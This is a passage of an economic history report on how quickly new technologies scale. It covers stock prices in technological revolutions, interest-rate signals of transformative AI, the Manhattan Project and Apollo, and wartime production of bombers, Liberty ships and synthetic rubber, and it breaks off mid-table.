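*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) shows how investors can lose money on a real breakthrough even when everyone is rational. In its model, a tiny "new economy" tries out an invention while a large "old economy" continues with existing methods.

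At first nobody knows how much the invention would add to productivity, which in the model means yearly output per unit of capital. The best guess is zero, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. This uncertainty makes the new companies' shares more valuable because growth compounds. If a company is equally likely to grow or shrink by 4% a year for 18 years, it will either double in size or lose about half, so on average it ends up 25% larger than it started.

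The new companies' results then gradually reveal how good the invention is. Converting the old economy is costly and irreversible, so it pays only if the estimated productivity gain exceeds a threshold:

threshold = −ln(1 − κ)/A + ½(γ − 1)·A·σ²

κ is the share of capital lost in conversion, γ measures investors' dislike of risk, and σ is the remaining uncertainty about the gain. A is slightly less than the number of years left to benefit from the gain. In the main version of the model, 10% of capital is lost in conversion, γ is 4, and the decision comes after eight years of learning, with 21 years left. A is then about 18 and σ about 3.5 percentage points, which gives a threshold of about 3.9 points a year. Of this, 0.6 points cover the capital lost in conversion, and the rest compensates for risk. About 2% of inventions meet the threshold.

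While the invention is confined to a few small companies, an investor can offset a failure with other holdings. As adoption across the whole economy becomes more likely, so does a disappointment that would make everyone poorer at once, and no mix of shares protects against that. Investors then demand a higher return, so they pay less for the same expected profits. In the model's formula for new companies' share prices, uncertainty raises the price if the old economy rejects the invention (a weight of +1) and lowers it if the old economy adopts the invention (a weight of 1 − 2γ, or −7).

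Good news about the invention therefore pushes share prices up by raising expected profits, but also pushes them down by making adoption more likely, which raises economy-wide risk. The effect of higher profits is stronger at first but is later outweighed by the effect of higher risk, so share prices rise and then fall even though the technology succeeds. Across 50,000 simulated histories, the average fall in those that ended in adoption lasted five years from peak to bottom. Greater uncertainty and faster adoption both made the rise and fall larger.

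Investors in the model can't profit by selling at the peak, because they don't yet know whether the economy will adopt the invention. The pattern appears only in hindsight, when someone picks out the inventions that succeeded.

Pástor and Veronesi compared the model with US share prices during the spread of railways (1830–1861) and the internet (1992–2005). For the internet period, they used the technology-heavy Nasdaq index to represent the new economy and shares on the New York and American stock exchanges to represent the old economy.

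| | Railways | Internet |
|---|---|---|
| Beta of the new shares | From 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856 | From 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in 2002 |
| Fall in the new shares | 58% (June 1853 to October 1857) | About 75% (March 2000 to October 2002) |
| Fall in other shares | 34% | Much smaller |
| Peak volatility of the new shares | 34% a year | 47% a year |
| Peak volatility of other shares | 23% a year | 21% a year |

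The rise in beta is the most useful evidence, because it shows the new shares moving more closely with the rest of the market, as the model predicts. The internet data fit the model well, and US productivity growth also picked up after 2002. The railway evidence is much weaker, because no month before 1848 has usable returns for more than five railway companies, and a banking panic in 1857 hit all shares.

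The economists Robert Shiller and Carlota Perez instead blame such booms and crashes on irrational investors. Pástor and Veronesi reply that investor error alone would not normally make beta rise, but they accept that it could contribute. Their model can't explain overinvestment, such as the optical fibre that companies laid in the 1990s and never used. The two explanations are compatible, and the EntreMed case shows that investors sometimes make large errors. On either account, a crash in a technology's shares is weak evidence that the technology has failed. US railway mileage more than tripled in the 1850s, even though railway shares lost over half their value during that decade.

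### What interest rates might reveal

Share prices mainly show which companies investors expect to profit. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that a breakthrough large enough to speed up the whole economy should also raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. People who expect AI to cause human extinction would also save less, with the same effect on rates.

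A standard formula for this relationship is

r = ρ + γg + m

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption and m is the yearly risk of extinction. As before, γ measures dislike of risk, which in this formula also sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and m is zero, growth of 2% a year implies an interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, the level at which Chow and colleagues call AI "transformative", implies 31%.

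Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds were associated with faster growth later in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. They prefer interest rates to share prices as a signal because faster growth raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them, so its overall effect on share prices is unclear. In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

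Low rates are weaker evidence than they may seem, however, because an unlikely growth explosion has little effect on a bond's price. Suppose growth might jump from 2% to 30% in 20 years. With the numbers above, a 30-year bond should yield about 12% a year if investors are certain of the jump. The yield is 5.1% if they give it a 50% chance and 3.3% if they give it a 10% chance, barely above the 3% they would accept if they expected no jump.

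The main objection is that growth may not make the people who buy bonds richer. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20% (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). Shareholders in the model collect the gains from AI, while the households that buy safe bonds expect to consume less and so want to save more.

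Bond prices have moved in the direction Maresca predicts. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 dates on which leading companies released AI models, from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this was chance, they compared the release dates with randomly chosen dates in the same years. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected human-level AI sooner.

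In the simplest economic model, each release would have cut investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, which is a strange response to better AI. The gains could instead be going to rich households that save much of their income, or better AI could be making government debt safer by improving the public finances. The type of release may also matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) extended the comparison to AI models whose weights (internal numerical settings) anyone can download, and Andrews and Farboodi report that yields rose around those releases. Bond investors seem to respond to AI news, but economists can't yet tell from the direction of the response whether investors expect faster growth.

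### From share prices to factories

Share prices adjusted to most of these claims within days or weeks, but production responds much more slowly. In 1954, Lithium Corporation's share price rose to 5.6 times its starting level, while its reported sales rose by 38%, from $2.3 million to $3.2 million. Sales then roughly doubled in each of the next two years, to $12.2 million in 1956, before levelling off.

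Even that growth owed little to how quickly the stock market reacted. By 10 March 1954, before the public knew that Castle Bravo was a hydrogen bomb, the company already had an expansion programme at its North Carolina site that would cost $7 million, more than twice its sales for that year. A high share price can make such a plant easier to finance, but it doesn't show how long the plant will take to build.

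## Government crash programmes: the Manhattan Project and Apollo

Private investors often gain by waiting for proof, but a government that fears losing a war may proceed without it. A crash programme is a government effort that accepts high cost and waste to finish sooner. The two best-known examples are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which landed people on the Moon.

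The US government paid for most of the Manhattan Project and Apollo before anyone had shown that their goals were achievable, so they show how fast a country can build when it commits to an unproven technology. The Soviet and British bomb programmes are a closer comparison for scaling up a proven technology, because both governments made their main commitment after Hiroshima.

### What the government knew when it paid

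An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of a material whose atoms split easily. One candidate was uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. The other was plutonium, which has to be made in a reactor. In 1942 laboratories could produce only tiny samples of either.

*The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy, describes a series of growing commitments, each made on incomplete evidence.

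| Date | Money | What scientists knew |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000 | Uranium atoms could split and release energy |
| December 1941 | $400,000 for one method of separating uranium | A bomb looked feasible, but estimates of the uranium-235 it needed ran from 2 to 100 kg |
| June 1942 | About $85 million | Four ways of making bomb fuel looked possible, and none had worked outside a laboratory |
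| December 1942 | About $400 million in total | A chain reaction worked, at half a watt |
| February 1944 | Effectively unlimited | The first large uranium plant kept breaking down, and the second lacked a vital component |

On 1 December 1942, General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building a plutonium plant. The first chain reaction came a day later, so it didn't trigger the spending.

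President Roosevelt approved the full programme on 28 December. He had before him the *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) by Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science administrator. The report put the odds that uranium-235 would explode at 95% or better, but left open whether plutonium would. Bush saw an extremely small chance of regular bomb production before June 1944 and a good chance by the middle of 1945. Gosling says the report put the cost at $500 million, but the figure in the report is $400 million, including $85 million already available. Bush added that nobody could yet estimate the exact amount "even approximately".

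Few private investors would have accepted those terms, and Bush doubted that Congress would either. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) reports that he feared any appropriations committee would dismiss the bomb as science fiction, and that he asked Roosevelt to keep the request away from them.

Fear that Germany would build a bomb first made waiting seem too dangerous and did much to justify the spending. Bush thought Germany might be as much as a year ahead, but its programme had stalled by the middle of 1942 and never got beyond the laboratory.

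### Several routes at once

Groves and his advisers couldn't tell which method of making bomb fuel would work, so they paid for several:

- **Gaseous diffusion** pumped uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. Uranium-235 is slightly lighter and passes through a little more easily.
- **Electromagnetic separation** fired charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more.
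- **Reactors** turned ordinary uranium into plutonium, which chemists then had to extract by remote control because of the radiation.
- **Centrifuges** spun the gas to separate it by weight. Groves cancelled this method in November 1942 because the test machines kept shaking themselves apart, though most enrichment plants use it today.

In late 1942 a committee of engineers ranked diffusion first and saw the electromagnetic method mainly as a way to make small samples, since a kilogram a day would need at least 22,000 separating units. But the diffusion plant, K-25, went up at Oak Ridge in Tennessee before anyone could make a usable barrier, which needed millions of microscopic holes per square inch and had to resist a corrosive gas. In July 1943 the bomb designers at Los Alamos also warned that they might need three times as much fuel as they had thought. Groves responded by doubling the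 electromagnetic plant, Y-12.

Y-12's magnets needed a lot of copper, which was scarce in wartime, so the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead. The first magnets then failed because of rust and sediment in their cooling oil, and the first four production units didn't run together until April 1944, four months late.

That spring J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, pointed Groves to a fifth method, which the project had dismissed. The navy was separating uranium in tall columns, hot on one side and cold on the other. Groves ordered a plant with 2,142 of these columns, based on a navy plant with 100, and it was running by March 1945.

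The three uranium enrichment methods used at Oak Ridge each fell short on their own but worked in combination. The thermal and gaseous diffusion plants partially enriched the uranium, and the electromagnetic plant, Y-12, enriched it further to make the fuel for the Hiroshima bomb. Running approaches in parallel can therefore work even if none of them fully succeeds.

### DuPont and the plutonium plant

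Private firms did most of the building. Stone & Webster designed and built Y-12, Tennessee Eastman ran it, and Westinghouse, General Electric and Allis-Chalmers supplied equipment. DuPont took on the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State.

DuPont was reluctant to take on the plutonium work. Its managers learned the work's purpose in November 1942, and their staff spent three days reviewing it. According to a government memorandum reproduced in the B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, they found "obvious grave difficulties but no apparent fatal obstacles". They thought mass production by 1945 was possible but unlikely. The company signed a preliminary contract on 21 December, after the government insisted.

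The terms removed both profit and risk for DuPont. The company, still sensitive to accusations of profiteering in the First World War, took a fee of one dollar above its costs and gave up any patents. Bush had recommended that the government accept liability for all damage, and his report mentions a very slight chance of an accident that would destroy all life over a large area. DuPont's decision is therefore weak evidence of how a company would weigh a commercial opportunity, but it suggests that liability can matter as much as finance when a technology is new and dangerous.

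By September 1943, laboratories had made about four-millionths of a pound of plutonium. Hanford was supposed to make a pound a day. A chemical company would normally run a small plant before designing a large one. DuPont did build a small plant at Oak Ridge, with at most 0.4% of the capacity of a single Hanford unit, but its engineers had to design Hanford at the same time, using laboratory data. Some findings from Oak Ridge still came early enough to use at Hanford. For example, tests showed that one of the chemicals chosen for extracting plutonium was unsuitable for a later step, so Hanford switched to another.

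The memorandum also warned that by-products might "poison" the reaction, and a year later this happened. The first Hanford reactor started up on 27 September 1944, began losing power after three hours, and stopped the next evening. The cause was xenon, a by-product that absorbs the neutrons a chain reaction needs. DuPont's engineers had installed many spare fuel tubes, over the objections of scientists who thought the engineers were too cautious. The tubes let operators add enough uranium to overcome the effect. Without them the reactor might have been useless, since radiation made many parts impossible to repair. Los Alamos received its first plutonium on 2 February 1945.

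Plutonium nearly became unusable for the project in July 1944, when the first Hanford reactor was almost finished. The original bomb design fired one piece of plutonium into another, and Los Alamos abandoned it because tests showed that reactor-made plutonium would go off too early. The only alternative was implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. By this report's definition, the bomb became a proven technology only on 16 July 1945, when implosion worked at the Trinity test in New Mexico, two years and seven months after the first chain reaction.

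### Half a million workers

The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944 (Wellerstein, 2013, *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*). Less than two years earlier, the project had existed mainly on paper. The peak workforce was only about 0.2% of the US labour force, but keeping the posts filled took far more people. Contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that some 485,000 people worked on the project up to August 1945, assuming few joined twice.

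Construction workers left quickly. Average monthly turnover was 20% among construction workers at Hanford and 17% at Oak Ridge, compared with 6.6% among Oak Ridge plant operators. At 20% turnover, an employer with 45,000 posts has to hire 9,000 people a month to keep them filled. At Hanford, three workers resigned for every one dismissed. Illness was the most common reason for resigning, and only 2% of those who resigned complained about wages. Recruiters there interviewed more than 225,000 people to fill roughly 50,000 jobs, according to a tour manager quoted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Hanford Construction Camp*.

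Planners also underestimated how many people would come. They designed Oak Ridge for 13,000 people, but by September 1945 it had 75,000 residents. Housing, recreation and higher pay reduced turnover at Hanford, so a project in a remote place may need to build a decent town as well as a factory.

### A huge overrun, almost on time

The Manhattan Project was originally estimated to cost about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but it spent about $1.3 billion in those years, nine times as much. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives the same estimate alongside a final cost of $2.2 billion, which is 15 times as much but covers a different period. Bush's later estimate of $400 million was too low by a factor of about five.

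The next table compares the estimates in Bush's report with the spending up to the end of 1945 in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. The comparison is rough because the final figures include running costs.

| Plant | Estimate, December 1942 | Spent by end of 1945 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion (K-25) | $150 million | $512 million | 3.4 |
| Plutonium (Hanford) | $100 million | $390 million | 3.9 |
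| Electromagnetic (Y-12) | $10 million | $478 million | 48 |
| Heavy water | $20 million | $27 million | 1.3 |

Y-12 accounts for about 40% of the extra cost in the table. Bush had budgeted for a small plant making 100 grams a day, but Groves expanded it into one of the project's largest factories after the other routes ran into trouble. Much of the overrun therefore paid for a backup in case those routes failed. The rest came from ordinary causes, such as expensive redesigns and an overly optimistic plan to drop most of the methods early.

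The schedule held up much better. Bush had predicted bombs by the middle of 1945, and the Trinity test took place in mid-July. When something went wrong, Groves built more plants rather than accept a later date.

The Manhattan Project needed first claim on scarce materials as well as money. Bush warned in his report that without it, delays might make the project pointless. Groves got that priority, but a country can't give it to every project at once.

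### Apollo

President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit to landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade. The Soviet Union had put the first human into space six weeks earlier, and NASA, the US space agency, had only 15 minutes of experience with human spaceflight. But engineers understood the physics far better than Bush's scientists had understood plutonium, and work on the main rocket engine had begun in the 1950s. The doubts were about whether such a large and complicated machine could work reliably.

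NASA's budget records show how the money followed. The fiscal years in the table ran from July to June.

| Fiscal year | Apollo funding | Event in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $0.16 billion | NASA awards the first big spacecraft and rocket contracts |
| 1963 | $0.62 billion | NASA chooses to send a separate small lander down from lunar orbit |
| 1964 | $2.27 billion | Managers decide to test whole rockets at once instead of stage by stage |
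| 1965 | $2.61 billion | The contractor workforce reaches its peak |
| 1966 | $2.97 billion | First uncrewed flight of an Apollo spacecraft |
| 1967 | $2.92 billion | A fire during a ground test kills three astronauts |
| 1968 | $2.56 billion | First flight of the Saturn V Moon rocket |
| 1969 | $2.03 billion | First crewed Apollo flights |
| 1970 | $1.69 billion | Apollo 11 lands on 20 July 1969 |
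| 1971–73 | $1.59 billion in total | The last four landings |

Funding took about two and a half years to reach $2 billion a year, because NASA first had to choose a design and sign contracts. NASA's contractor workforce grew from 36,500 people in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, or about 60% a year, and had roughly halved by the time of the Moon landing. These totals cover all of NASA's programmes, so Apollo's own workforce was smaller.

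As in the Manhattan Project, established companies did most of the work on Apollo. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built one stage of the Saturn V, and IBM built its guidance unit. North American also built the main spacecraft, and Grumman built the lander. The Saturn V rockets cost $6.4 billion, a third of the programme's $19.4 billion total.

Testing the whole rocket at once saved time, much as skipping pilot plants had. Engineers had planned to fly the first stage with dummy upper stages, then add live ones over several launches. Instead, the first Saturn V flew in November 1967 with all three stages live. The flight succeeded, and the third Saturn V carried astronauts round the Moon in December 1968.

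Apollo kept closer to its budget than the Manhattan Project did. Kennedy told Congress that his new space goals would need an extra $7–9 billion over five years, and Apollo received $8.6 billion in fiscal years 1962 to 1966. The Moon landing came eight years and two months after his speech. Apollo took three times as long as the Manhattan Project took to get from the first chain reaction to the Trinity test, even though it had ample money, a single goal and mostly known physics.

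### How big the programmes were

The Congressional Research Service compares the Manhattan Project and Apollo, on a common scale, with the energy research that the US government funded after the 1973 oil crisis.

| | Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | Apollo, 1960–73 | Energy research, 1975–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion | $40 billion |
| Average per year | $4 billion | $7 billion | $7 billion |
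| Share of federal spending in peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Share of GDP in peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Other sources give Apollo a larger share. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an essay for Epoch AI, uses 0.8% of GDP because it counts all of NASA, which also ran satellites, planetary probes and aircraft research. The Congressional Research Service reports that NASA received $4.5 billion in fiscal 1966, of which $3.0 billion went to Apollo. That would put NASA's share at only about 0.6%, but the $4.5 billion appears to leave out construction and administration. NASA's total outlays that year were about $5.9 billion, or 0.8% of GDP. The 0.8% figure is therefore right for NASA as a whole, but 0.4% is the better figure for Apollo itself. At today's GDP, 0.4% would be about $122 billion a year, less than large technology companies now spend on data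 centres.

A note in the Congressional Research Service comparison gives 1946 as the peak year of Manhattan Project funding. The date is probably a mistake, though it doesn't affect the comparison. The historian Robert S. Norris posted the monthly figures from the official history, which the Service also cites, in a comment on Wellerstein's article. They add up to $939 million in 1944, $610 million in 1945 and $281 million in 1946. By fiscal year, the peak was 1945. The Service's own percentage of GDP also fits 1944, when the total was about 0.4% of GDP, better than 1946, when it was about 0.1%.

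### What happened after the proof

Spending on the Manhattan Project fell after it succeeded, while spending on Apollo began to fall well before the first Moon landing. NASA stopped ordering Saturn V rockets in 1968, and the last crew left the Moon in December 1972. Nobody built a bigger fleet, because the only customer, the US government, had achieved its goal of reaching the Moon first.

The bomb went into production slowly at first. By the US government's declassified count, the stockpile grew from 2 weapons in 1945 to 9 in 1946 and 13 in 1947. The factories already existed in 1945, but for two years the government lacked a strong reason to hurry, and skilled staff left while Congress argued about who should control atomic energy. The stockpile then jumped to 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened and new designs used less fuel.

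These cases suggest that a proven technology scales up only if demand continues after the demonstration. Demand that comes from a race can end at that point.

### Building a bomb that had already worked

After August 1945 every government knew an atomic bomb could work. The Soviet Union had a small wartime project, and Stalin turned it into a crash programme within two weeks of Hiroshima. British scientists had helped start the American effort and worked at Los Alamos, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended the sharing of nuclear secrets. In January 1947 the British government decided to build its own bomb.

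| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | December 1942 | August 1945 | January 1947 |
| First reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 | August 1947 |
| First large plutonium reactor | September 1944 | June 1948 | October 1950 |
| First test | July 1945 | August 1949 | October 1952 |
| Commitment to test | 2.6 years | 4.0 years | 5.7 years |

Both followers took longer than the United States, even though they knew the goal was possible. The gap is smaller if the American effort is measured from January 1942, when Roosevelt first approved it, but the United States was still faster, at three and a half years. The Soviet Union and the United States each took about 32 months from first reactor to first test.

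The Soviet programme also had spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed information to Moscow from 1942 to 1949, including a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of it. Fuchs's information spared Soviet designers some serious mistakes, such as the failed gun design. The historian David Holloway concluded that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, so espionage saved perhaps two or three years.

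Even with stolen drawings, the Soviet Union still needed uranium. It had very little, and had to search occupied Germany and open mines in eastern Europe and central Asia, whereas the Americans had 1,200 tons of high-grade ore in a Staten Island warehouse in 1942. It also had to build reactors and chemical plants in a country devastated by the war. Wellerstein cites estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet bomb, close to the American total, and many of them were prisoners.

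Britain, by contrast, had scientists who knew the American design first-hand and needed no spies, but its government was nearly bankrupt and gave the project less money and fewer engineers. Its first large reactor started up almost four years after the decision to build a bomb. China, which was poorer still, took nearly ten years to get from its decision to build a bomb to its first test (1955 to 1964), with Soviet help for part of that time.

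After hearing from industrialists in June 1945, an advisory committee estimated that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in production plants. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. The industrialists had judged by how long it would take to build the factories, which was a better guide than how long it would take to learn how to make a bomb.

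For a device as demanding as an atomic bomb, a rival that starts after the device has been shown to work may need four to six years to build its first one. Knowing that something works removes the risk of total failure and most of the wasted effort, but it does much less to shorten the time needed to find raw materials and build plants.

### Money without a guaranteed buyer

The oil crises of the 1970s led to an effort that politicians compared to a war. From 1975 to 1980 the US government spent as much per year on energy research, adjusted for inflation, as it had on average for Apollo. The results disappointed most observers, although some of the work on solar cells and shale gas proved useful decades later.

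The Congressional Research Service offers two explanations. First, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one goal, whereas energy research was supposed to deliver a variety of energy sources, commercial success and a cleaner environment, and these aims sometimes conflicted. Second, the government was the customer for bombs and Moon rockets, while new energy technologies had to win private buyers. In 2009 members of Congress proposed a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence" with seven goals, including a sustainable fusion reaction for large-scale electricity, but the House rejected it.

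The Synthetic Fuels Corporation helps to show which explanation matters more. Congress created it in 1980 to finance large plants that would make fuel from coal and oil shale. The technology was better proven than fusion is now. Germany had run its wartime air force largely on fuel made from coal, and South Africa was making such fuel in commercial plants. The corporation had a clear target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. But the fuel cost more than oil, so the plan depended on oil prices staying high. Prices fell sharply instead, the Reagan administration had little enthusiasm for the scheme, and the corporation closed in 1986, far short of its target.

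A clear goal was therefore not enough. The atomic bomb did not have to compete on price, but fuel does, because buyers can choose another supplier. A fusion power plant would also have to compete, unless a government promised to buy its electricity at any price.

### The crash programmes that failed

Governments have also spent heavily on rushed programmes that failed. The United States worked on a nuclear-powered bomber from 1946 and spent about $1 billion before Kennedy cancelled it in March 1961, two months before his Moon speech. The Soviet Union also tried to reach the Moon, but its N1 rocket failed on all four launches between 1969 and 1972. Germany and Japan started atomic research during the Second World War, but neither built a bomb.

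People who call for a new Manhattan Project rarely mention less successful crash programmes. Nobody has a complete list of such programmes, so their success rate and the average time they save are unknown. The Manhattan Project and Apollo show the fastest that a rich country has gone from laboratory to working device. They don't show that another technology would move as quickly with the same money, and they are even weaker evidence of how fast it could be mass-produced, because neither programme had to make millions of copies of its device.

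## Sudden demand for products that already worked: war production, vaccines and drugs

Unlike the builders of the first atomic bombs and Moon rockets, makers of bombers, cargo ships and vaccines have had to produce thousands or billions of units at short notice, often from designs that engineers had largely settled before the orders came. Economists call a sudden, large rise in demand a "demand shock."

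### Six demand shocks compared

In their study of robot production, Denain and Rivière compared annual multipliers before and after six demand shocks. The last two columns of the table are derived from their figures.

| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Ratio | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.24 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.74 | 6 months |
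| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.45 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Small military drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.19 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock raises the multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Three of the six cases fall within that range, and fighter planes slightly exceed it. Rubber is far above it, mainly because the industry started from almost nothing, and drones are below it.

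The drone figure, a multiplier of 1.32 a year, may describe the whole drone market. Denain and Rivière label the row as world production of FPV drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. But they also report that FPV output rose from artisan workshops to more than 2 million a year, which is much faster growth. They estimate that production of all drones doubles every 33 months, a multiplier of 1.29 a year.

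The ratio is also a poor guide to speed. Tanks and shells have almost the same ratio, but tank output doubled in 6 months and shell output in 16. American tank production was already growing fast before the shock because the country had begun to rearm. The doubling time is a more useful guide to how long a scale-up takes, and in five of the six cases it was between 5 and 16 months.

Shells are the simplest product in the table, yet their output grew more slowly than fighter plane output. The United States made about 14,000 of the standard 155 mm shells a month in early 2022 and about 40,000 a month in late 2024. The country had few plants that could make them and had stopped producing the explosive TNT in the 1980s. Manufacturers also wanted long contracts before they built new production lines, and governments were slow to sign them.

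### Willow Run

Ford's bomber factory at Willow Run, near Detroit, is the best-known example of a car company turning to war work. Ford built the factory on farmland rather than converting a car plant, and transferred its engineers and methods there. The dates below come from *Willow Run's Glory Days*, by Sherman and Shackman, and from a *Chronology* of the plant and its housing.

| Date | Progress |
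|---|---|
| February 1941 | The army sends Ford a letter of intent |
| April 1941 | Ford breaks ground |
| November 1941 | Production work begins |
| September 1942 | The first B-24 bomber is finished |
| January 1943 | 31 aircraft in the month |
| June 1943 | 190 aircraft; the workforce peaks at 42,506 |
| March 1944 | 453 aircraft, about one an hour |
| June 1944 | The workforce is down to 28,411 |

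Construction was fast, but the first bomber came 17 months after groundbreaking, and output peaked 18 months later. Most of the delay came from tooling. Consolidated, which had designed the B-24, fitted major parts by hand, so no two planes were quite alike, and Ford's visitors found no usable blueprints. Ford needed more than 30,000 metal dies to stamp the parts, as many as for eight or nine changes of car model. Its engineers also redesigned parts to suit mass production. For example, they replaced a landing-gear pivot that had nearly a hundred welds with three large castings.

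Workers were also hard to house. By early 1942 there were no rooms to rent within 15 miles of the plant, and the first public dormitories opened only in February 1943. In August 1943 the Army Air Forces were still confronting Ford over missed schedules.

Ford started later than most of its rivals and needed more help from aircraft companies than it had expected, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces. But output then rose almost 15-fold between January 1943 and March 1944, and the price of a B-24 fell from $238,000 in 1942 to $137,000 in 1944. Charles Sorensen, Ford's production chief, had estimated that building a bomber an hour would take 100,000 workers. The plant reached that rate with fewer than half that number, though Ford had moved some of the work to subcontractors in 1943.

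A firm can retool much faster for a product it already knows how to make, as the later use of the Willow Run building shows. After a fire destroyed its transmission factory in 1953, General Motors took over Willow Run, converted it in 12 weeks, and began making automatic transmissions there.

Mass production also needs a stable design, and the air force kept asking for changes. Factories therefore built standard aircraft, which were then flown to modification centres to have armour, guns or radios added for a particular theatre of war. The government set up 28 centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, points out that workers there sometimes removed equipment the factory had just installed. Factory output therefore somewhat overstates how many aircraft were ready to fight.

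Across the whole industry, the number of military aircraft built each year rose almost 16-fold between 1940 and 1944. Output by weight rose 45-fold because the later planes were much bigger. On average, annual output grew 2.0-fold each year by number and 2.6-fold by weight. Factory space grew perhaps 12-fold and the workforce perhaps 16-fold.

Managers were among the scarcest resources. The five leading aircraft makers employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. According to a study quoted in the official history, one of the main limits on the speed of expansion was the time needed to recruit managers and form them into working teams.

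The industry did have one large advantage in that its products already existed. Field found that every American military aircraft that saw major use in the war had been designed before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and all but four models had also flown by then. The war sped up production far more than design.

### Liberty ships

The Liberty ship was a plain cargo vessel, built to replace ships faster than German submarines could sink them. American yards built only 71 merchant ships between 1930 and 1937, but 5,777 between 1939 and 1945, according to UNC Charlotte. About half of those were Liberties. The design was based on an old British one, and British buyers had brought plans and an order for 60 freighters to the United States in September 1940.

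The time needed to build each ship fell steeply.

| Ships | Days from laying the keel to delivery |
|---|---|
| West Coast cargo ships, First World War | 309 |
| *Patrick Henry*, the first Liberty ship, 1941 | 244 |
| Wartime standard for a Liberty ship | 105 |
| Typical Liberty ship at the fastest yards, 1943–44 | about 40 or fewer |

The first and third figures come from a wartime report in Time. In November 1942 one yard launched a ship less than five days after laying its keel, but this was a publicity stunt that depended on weeks of preparation.

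Shipbuilders understood that a yard's output depended on how long each ship occupied a slipway, the sloping platform where workers assemble the hull before launch. So they shortened that time by building large sections elsewhere and lifting them into place. Cranes working in groups of four lifted whole 200-ton deckhouses. A yard with 11 slipways makes three ships a month if each ship occupies its slipway for 110 days, and 12 if each leaves after 27 days. Oregon Shipbuilding reached the higher rate, making 12 ships in a month from 11 slipways.

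The keel-to-delivery figures therefore also understate how long the later ships took to build, because yards did much of the work on them before laying the keel. Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3* puts the total at about 85 days in 1943, including the time to make the sections. By then, roughly two years after the programme began, American yards were finishing 3.4 Liberty ships a day.

Experience in shipbuilding mattered less than one might expect. Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade* reports that Henry Kaiser, a construction contractor new to the business, built a third of the Liberty ships. His workers finished some ships at Richmond, California, before the yard itself was complete. To keep small faults from delaying production, builders often completed a ship as planned and sent it straight to a repair yard, where workers replaced items such as doors.

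### Synthetic rubber

By the spring of 1942 Japan had captured the plantations that supplied about 90% of American rubber. Every tank, truck and aircraft needed it, and the United States made very little synthetic rubber.

German chemists had made a good general-purpose synthetic rubber in 1929 by linking two simple compounds, butadiene and styrene, and German factories were producing it before the war. Standard Oil of New Jersey held rights to the patents, but the United States lacked factories to make the rubber and a supply of butadiene for them.

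The government spent about $700 million on some 50 plants, which private companies ran. It also persuaded the main rubber firms to share their patents and agree on a single recipe, so that each plant could copy the others.

| Year | US synthetic rubber, all types (tons) | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | about 8,000 | – |
| 1942 | about 22,000 | 2.8 |
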